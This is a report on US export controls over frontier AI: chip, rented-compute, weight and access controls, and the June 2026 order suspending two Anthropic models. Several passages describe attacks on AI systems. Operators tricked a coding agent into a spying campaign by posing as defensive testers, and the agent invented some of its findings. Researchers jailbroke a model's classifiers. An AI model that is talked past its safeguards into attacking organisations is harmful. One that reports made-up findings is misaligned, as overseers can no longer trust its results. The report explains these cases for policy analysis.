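# Restricting frontier AI across borders: export controls, foreign access and rival states

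## How frontier AI crosses borders, and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions in science or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all such models, and people in most other countries use them. Restricting frontier AI across borders means limiting who abroad may use these models, or who may obtain the chips needed to build and run them. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it restricted access to the models themselves, ordering Anthropic, an American developer, to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only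 by disabling both models for every customer.

### Models, weights and two kinds of release

The best-known frontier models are American: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The leading Chinese ones include Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called its weights. During training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model's output comes close to what its makers want. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model.

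Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what export controls on AI mean for smaller states. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, though running the model takes servers full of specialised chips. Training such a model is enormously expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal whether the developer releases the file.

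The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. The maker can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model.

The maker of an open-weight model posts the model file for anyone to download and cannot recall it. Users can run the model on their own machines, adapt it and retrain it to remove its safeguards. IISD, a policy institute, says in its summary of an international expert report on AI safety that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Open-weight release and access through an API are both common. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, 45 were available through an API, and the next largest group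 was open-weight models with no limits on use.

### The path of one request

Suppose a security analyst at a bank in Lyon asks a closed American model to look for flaws in the bank's payment software. The request involves the bank, a cloud platform, the maker of the model and the owner of the chips, and a government can intervene with any of them.

From the bank's account, the seller knows a company name, a billing address and the internet address the request came from. A government can require the seller to turn away named companies or customers in certain countries, and sellers can do that reasonably well, at least with customers who don't hide their identity or location. But the account doesn't show whether the analyst is a citizen of France, Morocco or the United States. According to Rozenshtein, this is why an order about foreign nationals became a worldwide shutdown.

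Many businesses buy a model from a cloud company rather than from its maker. The cloud company has its own contracts and customer list, so it must also act if the model is to be taken off the market. On the night of the June order, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

The analyst's question next reaches the model's maker, whose software screens it and may refuse it, since a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a bank or an attacker. A government can tell the maker to block some uses, serve only approved customers, or withdraw the model. Because few companies make closed frontier models, a letter to just one of them can have a large effect. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and both models were unavailable within hours.

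Chips in a data centre then compute the answer. The model's maker often does not own these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Controls on chips would not affect the bank in Lyon tonight, because they work slowly, by limiting who can train and run a rival model. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them in a third country.

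The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, issued a rule against such renting in November 2026 (BIS, 2026). (Its announcement uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term since September for artificial intelligence.) The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

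If the analyst had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on the bank's own servers, most of this path would not exist. The bank would not need an account with the maker, and no one outside the bank would see the question. A government could have restricted the release of the weights or the sale of the servers. After that, it could forbid the bank to use the model if the bank was under its jurisdiction.

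### Two producer states

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states and all other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states. They estimate that the two producers together account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Other counts show a very uneven split between the two. The research group Epoch AI tracks where AI chips end up in its *Geopolitics of AI* series, and it also tracks which companies own them. Stanford's index counts models.

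| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power by final location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up roughly a third of China's computing power. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The people who compile the list choose models by hand, for technical advances but also for historical importance or citations. They count a model with authors in two countries for both.

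Even so, with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI chips, China produced well over half as many notable models as the United States, and its best models trail the American ones by months rather than years. A large lead in computing power evidently does not produce an equally large lead in models. The American advantage is clearer in sales, where China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

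No other country comes close. South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, and Britain, France and Canada produced one each. Catching up gets harder every year because, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the cost of working at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 annually. But the producer states themselves depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which according to Stanford HAI fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

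### What the restrictions are meant to prevent

Cyberattack is the most immediate concern and the best documented. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the operators tricked the company's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against some thirty organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some of its findings, so people had to check them.

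Models have improved since. In July 2026, British and American government testers published results of tests on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to break through. The strongest closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, got all the way through in six or seven out of ten attempts.

Defenders can use the same skill. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Until then only attackers had known about the flaw, and SQLite's developers were able to fix it before anyone exploited it. Withholding a model from foreign attackers therefore also withholds it from foreign defenders, including the bank in Lyon.

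A capable model might guide someone with little training through steps in making a dangerous pathogen that today require an expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than thirty countries backed, lists biological and chemical risks beside cyberattacks under malicious use, and Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes the concern as growing. Biological risk is harder to measure than cyber risk because testers cannot let a model try to make a real pathogen the way they can let it attack a simulated network. Developers concede that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence institute RUSI.

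The remaining concern is America's lead in AI, which US officials want to keep for the sake of the country's armed forces, intelligence services and economy. A model that helps a rival's engineers and scientists could shorten that lead even if nobody misused it.

This last concern leads to a different kind of restriction from the other two. Criminals and terrorists can live anywhere, so someone worried about misuse has much more reason to check what users are doing than what nationality they hold. But protecting a lead over rival states requires attention to which state is behind the user. A ban on foreigners therefore fits the strategic concern better than the dangers governments usually cite in public.

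### Export, re-export, licence, deemed export

The main legal tool of the United States has been export control, which requires a government licence before a listed item goes to certain countries, users or uses. *Part 734* of BIS's regulations sets their scope and contains the basic definitions.

Sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means is an export. A Texas firm exports when it mails a machine part to Hamburg, and also when it emails the part's design file there.

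A re-export is a shipment of an item that American rules cover from one foreign country to another. If a dealer in Dubai sells an American-made server to a buyer in Kazakhstan, the rules still apply, although no American takes part in the sale. They can also apply to foreign products, usually when controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value, according to *What is a reexport?*, a BIS guide for companies abroad.

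Many items need no licence. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A manufacturer may be able to ship an infrared camera to Canada without a licence but have to get one from BIS before selling the same model in Vietnam.

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled technical drawings to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The *Deemed Export* guidance from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, gives similar examples, such as reading plans, having a conversation or receiving hands-on training. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

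Congress and BIS designed these categories for objects and technical know-how, and they fit AI unevenly. Sending a closed model's weights abroad is plainly an export. But when the analyst in Lyon sends a question and gets a paragraph back, the weights don't move, and Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that remote use counts as an export. BIS has declined since 2009 to treat cloud services as something it can control, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief on a bill in Congress that would settle the matter. The November rule on rented computing applies to the chips in the data centre. The regulations exclude software that its maker has published without restrictions on further distribution, and open-weight models that anyone may download and pass on appear to fit that description.

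So a government may have the power to cut off the bank in Lyon but very little power over a laboratory in Beijing that trains its own models. Assessing a restriction means establishing what it denies to rivals, how it harms everyone else, and how long it lasts. The bank is harmed the same day, when a tool it relies on stops working. The rival's loss depends on whether it already has a comparable model or can download one, and ends once it has one.

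## Choosing what to control: chips, rented computing, weights or access to the model

A government that wants to keep frontier AI from some foreign users can restrict the chips used to build and run a model, the renting of those chips, the model's weights, or access to the finished model. The United States has issued rules or orders on all four since 2022, although it dropped the rule on weights without enforcing it. The four controls differ considerably in how soon they work and whom they affect.

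### Chips

The American chip controls on China date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, equipment for making them, and computers containing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls a year later. The rules grade chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

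A ban on chip sales doesn't affect models that already exist. A Chinese developer can keep using the chips it has, and it falls behind only as competitors elsewhere add newer ones. That takes years, during which the government that imposed the ban has to update its limits, catch smugglers and resist pressure from its own chip companies.

The pressure succeeded in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for such sales. Chris McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* lists the conditions. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000, which allows chips 13 times as powerful as before. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The exporter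 must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that the buyer will keep military users out. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who would ban all AI chip sales to China, points out that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove such a certificate false.

Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, and by January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

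By then Beijing was restricting imports of the chips. It had already ordered state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, as FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) describes, and it made private companies apply for import licences. The first deliveries under those licences came in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Under the American rule, however, officials must presume refusal when a Chinese company wants chips for a data centre abroad.

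Chips caught between the two policies may be collecting in Hong Kong, since American export law treats it as part of China while Beijing's limits apply to the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the previous year's market price of roughly $38,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 60,000 chips, a tenth of the reported stockpile.

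### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Other chips reach China without a licence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Sellers also hid chips inside larger contracts with Chinese institutions, most of which had ties to the government and the defence industry. Yang (2026) reported that some of the buyers were universities on an American blacklist. Fortune (2026) describes a message in which a New York marketing executive allegedly looked for partners to move chips to China and called the business "lucrative".

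The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, but Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips supply around a third of China's computing power implies a trade worth billions. Either investigators detect very little of this trade, or the estimate is too high.

The largest suspected channel is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an arm of a Chinese gaming business. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. Tom's Hardware reported that this appeared to be more than its declared data centres could hold. Cherney reported for Reuters that some of the hardware reached data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where it appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

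These are separate allegations. At the time, moving the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but leaving them in Malaysia and renting them to a company in Shanghai was generally legal.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In 2025 Nvidia asked the company for sales records and put it on a "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected a site, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police have found no offence but are still investigating. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. Megaspeed has said it is examining its export practices and welcomes appropriate scrutiny, according to AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export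 practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, the day before AsiaOne published *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The investigation had begun nearly two years earlier, if not more. If chips did go to China, they have probably been in use there for most of that time.

The US government accidentally created another gap in the controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide chip sales, which left exporters unsure whether sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. A year later, according to Quartz (2026), BIS issued guidance stating that these sales did need licences and had since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted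 that the guidance did not require anyone to switch off chips that had arrived in the meantime.

### Rented computing

A Chinese developer that can rent chips has little need to smuggle them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several rentals that were legal even though Washington had forbidden the sale of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

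The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the person doing so knows that the chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau, or subsidiaries anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

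"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the limit and Tencent's about 45 times. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, so a data centre that bought chips for local customers must check whether it needs a licence before renting them to a Chinese company.

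Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It covers an Alibaba subsidiary renting in Jakarta, but apparently not a Singapore-based start-up founded by Chinese engineers, unless the start-up has a Chinese parent. Press accounts of the rule differ, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

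BIS released the text on 15 or 16 November, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson says the 90 days also cover pending chip sales in general, but Morrison Foerster finds only a conditional 30-day allowance for chips already in transit. The public may comment until 19 January, and BIS may still change the rule.

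A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

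Controls on renting can work faster than controls on sales, because they can take away computing that a developer is already using. But a developer can evade them by spreading its work over unconnected data centres, each below the limit, or by renting through shell companies. The data-centre operator has to detect this, and Tan doubts that BIS, already stretched by checks on physical chips, could supervise the operator closely.

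The rule also exempts recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a shopping site or social network shows each user. The chips used for these systems can also train a language model, so the exemption will be hard to police.

Data centres inside the United States look like another gap. Tan pointed out before the rule came out that selling a chip to an American company for use in Texas is not an export. Renting that chip to a Chinese customer therefore appears to fall outside the new requirement. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close that gap. The November rule does not treat remote use as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud services without abandoning it.

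Supporters of restricting rented computing argue that it makes no sense to ban a company from buying a chip that it can freely rent. Tan sets out several objections. American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese customers of American clouds. Foreign data centres that find the checks too burdensome may buy Chinese chips instead, once China has enough to export. And Washington can use the threat of a cut-off as a bargaining tool only once. This last objection is much weaker now that Washington has acted, though Washington can still trade licences for concessions. The objection about Chinese chips becomes more important as Chinese factories catch up.

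### Weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control the models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, but exempted open-weight models. About 29,000 H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days.

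The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could obtain chips and weights fairly freely. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and BIS would refuse licences for them. All other countries, including India and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, and each had a cap on chips equal to about 50,000 H200s over three years.

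The cap had exceptions. BIS could approve particular data-centre operators in advance, and small purchases did not need a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* gives the small-purchase limit as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H200s. That is more than twice the computing power at which a data centre's service to Chinese customers now counts as "significant".

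Chip companies objected to the rule, and so did allied and partner governments, some of which it had placed in the middle tier. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally removed most of it, including 4E091. No entry on the control list now deals specifically with model weights.

A control on weights is appealing because whoever gets the file gets everything the training produced. It also places little burden on most developers. The maker of a closed model already wants to keep its weights private, so the control mainly affects where it may place its servers abroad and how well it must guard them. The control would hardly affect the bank in Lyon, or a user in Beijing who reached the model over the internet, since the rule covered transferring the file and not using the model. The law also cannot recover the file once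 a thief has copied it.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. A model as capable as those BIS had in mind in 2025 can then be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which puts it outside the control.

BIS could have lowered the compute threshold, but the rule would then have covered a growing number of weaker models. Counting training operations appeals to regulators because the developer knows the total before anyone has tested the model. But the total only measures how much computation went into a model, and the relationship between computation and ability changes every year. Outsiders also cannot easily check it. A threshold based on tested ability would stay useful for longer, but the government would have to examine each model before deciding whether the law applies.

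### Access to the model

Restricting access means telling the maker of a closed model whom it may serve, or for what purposes. It is the only one of the four controls that can take a finished model away from people already using it. The June 2026 order did so within hours.

Controlling access to the model also covers people whom the other controls miss. A criminal gang planning to break into hospitals doesn't need 760 H200s and wouldn't know how to use a file of weights. It needs an account, which the model's maker can close while still serving the bank. Chips and weights don't allow this kind of selection, because whoever holds them can use them for anything.

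Governments can control access to the model in addition to chips, rented computing or weights. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, for example, requires the exporter to certify that the Chinese buyer will not give restricted parties remote access to AI algorithms. In practice, Nvidia must vouch for how a customer like Tencent will deal with its own customers, and McGuire doubts that anyone can do so credibly.

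Against a rival state, restricting access to the model achieves less. A Chinese lab does not need Claude to train its own model, although it may gain something by learning from Claude's answers. Restricting access also loses most of its value once a comparable open-weight model appears. A broad order harms far more innocent users than a chip control does, because far more people use chatbots than buy 10,000 chips.

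### Have the chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

Of the four kinds of control, only the chip controls have a long record. They have been in force for four years and have clearly reduced the amount of computing in China. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would raise the AI computing installed in China during 2026 by 250 per cent over what Chinese chips alone would provide. This implies that Chinese chipmakers can supply the equivalent of only about 400,000 H200s that year. The reported Hong Kong stockpile, if it is real, is one and a half times that amount.

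High prices and large orders for Nvidia chips are further evidence that domestic chips do not serve Chinese companies as well. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow.

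But the American controls cannot account for all of the price increase, because the United States relaxed its H200 rule that same year. Much of the increase must have come from China's import limits and rising demand.

The effect on the models is harder to establish, because nobody knows how good China's models would have been with more chips. Its large output of notable models in 2025, from a small share of the world's chips, therefore doesn't settle whether the controls failed. The leading developers were also never fully cut off, since they could rent chips. The 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about three months. Results from before November 2026 therefore reflect a policy that banned developers from owning the chips but left them free to use them.

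Tan is cautious about how much renting matters, and says the 2,300 chips INF Tech rented were enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That holds for the largest training runs. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the chips would need about a year and a half for 10^26 operations, but a run a tenth of that size would take only eight weeks. Developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments, so a shortage of chips can slow a laboratory even if it has enough to train its next model.

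Other doubters expect the controls to backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry. James reports that Chinese chips have taken much of the home market. Nvidia argues that selling American chips widely is a better way to preserve the lead, because it keeps foreign developers tied to American technology.

The H200 episode is some evidence against that argument. When America offered the chips, China held most of them at the border and told companies to favour domestic ones, which suggests that it would seek independence whether or not America sold. But four years of controls may have led China to seek independence, in which case the offer came too late to test Nvidia's theory. Either way, easing the controls now seems unlikely to restore the old dependence.

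The controls have very probably left Chinese developers with fewer and more expensive chips than they would otherwise have had. Any estimate of how many months this has delayed their best models is still a guess.

### The four controls compared

The table assumes that the United States imposes each control and enforces it about as well as it has managed so far.

| Object of control | Speed | Reach | Leakage | Reversibility |
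|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slow: years, because developers keep the chips they have | Developers that depend on American chips; also buyers in countries suspected of diversion | Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and renting | Sales can resume, but the buyer may have turned to its own chips; nobody can recall a chip already sold |
| Rented computing | Months: existing services have 90 days to get a licence | Chinese companies renting on a large scale; also data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil | Shell companies, work split between data centres, and probably data centres in the United States | High while the chips stay outside China, though customers may leave |
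| Weights | Immediate for new transfers, no effect on copies already abroad | Closed models above the threshold; little effect on ordinary users | Theft and capable models below the threshold | The government can lift the rule, but nobody can recall a leaked copy |
| Access to the model | Hours | All users of a closed model, including criminals and defenders; little effect on rivals with their own models | False identities, resellers and comparable open-weight models | High: the maker can restore service quickly, though customers may have found a substitute |

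## Cutting off foreign access by order: the June 2026 case and its legal basis

The United States has only once used a formal order to cut foreign users off from a finished model, for 18 days in June 2026. The order relied on an interpretation of export law that no court appears to have ruled on, and it has since influenced how American companies release models at home.

### From release to restoration

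Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests or answers that look like part of a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 with Anthropic and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

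Officials changed their minds within three days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About 24 hours of scrambling followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

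Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or to release it to a foreign national anywhere, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off a bank in Lyon but not a Brazilian engineer working in Boston, so Anthropic would still have been breaking the law. The company had no reliable way to check nationality and no grace period in which to build one, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

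Negotiations began almost at once. Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department, along with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fortune reported that the annex listed over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Without the clause on foreign employees, each power company on the list would have had to sort its staff by nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any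 time".

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 was still off. That makes sense if knowing who the users are can partly replace filtering what they ask.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He cited BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. He did not publish any conditions, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

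Anthropic's concessions are clearer. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, fast warning of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

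Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about adding others, including foreign members of Glasswing, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them.

### The reasons each side gave

Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave a different account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to the export order as a last resort when it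 refused.

In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known, and said the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also said it had spent thousands of hours with government and private testers trying to break the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It added that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no company could release anything.

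Anthropic later tested the claim against other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, a military-intelligence service in Beijing could still get the same capabilities from a Chinese model.

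Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the government has published no tests of its own. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that officials make independent assessments (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for that work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extremely strong, but it does not say when they reached that view.

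The case for acting first is better than the thin evidence suggests. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was the same model, released to the general public with filters. An official who learned on a Thursday that one filter had failed could not know by Friday how many others would fail, and might have thought two weeks without a chatbot was justified.

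However, that argument supports taking the model offline for everyone, and the order applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied in full while leaving American criminals with access. Most likely, officials wanted the model withdrawn, as Sacks's account implies, and export law was the only power they had that could achieve this in an afternoon.

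The order also followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which in March had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as a munition. None of this proves that hostility motivated the order, but outsiders can't rule it out because the criteria are secret.

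### Two grounds in a private letter

BIS usually restricts exports by publishing a rule. An is-informed letter is quicker because BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item, user or use, and the requirement takes effect on receipt, with no public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chip equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. The letters have often preceded a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Earlier letters typically named a few buyers, whereas the June 2026 letter applied to every foreign person anywhere in the world.

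Kessler told the House committee that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He confirmed that no other agencies reviewed the Anthropic letter.

Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and it gives two legal grounds.

One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Four House members from both parties then sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they believe the same section requires before officials label something an emerging technology. If he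 hadn't, they asked on what basis the department claimed authority to skip those steps. A month later, Kessler answered that the law didn't require consultation.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks officials had some factual basis for fearing this, given what the models can reportedly do. But the section concerns a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person.

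The government could defend the order's breadth by arguing that a Russian intelligence officer would not register from Moscow under his own name, so an order limited to Russian users would miss him. But buyers can hide behind front companies to get other products too, and BIS normally deals with this by requiring sellers to check their customers. If the possibility of disguise were enough, section 744.22 would allow worldwide controls on nearly any product, and its list of countries would have no purpose.

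### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Even with good grounds, BIS can require a licence only for an export, re-export or transfer of something the law covers. The main legal question the June order left open is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user.

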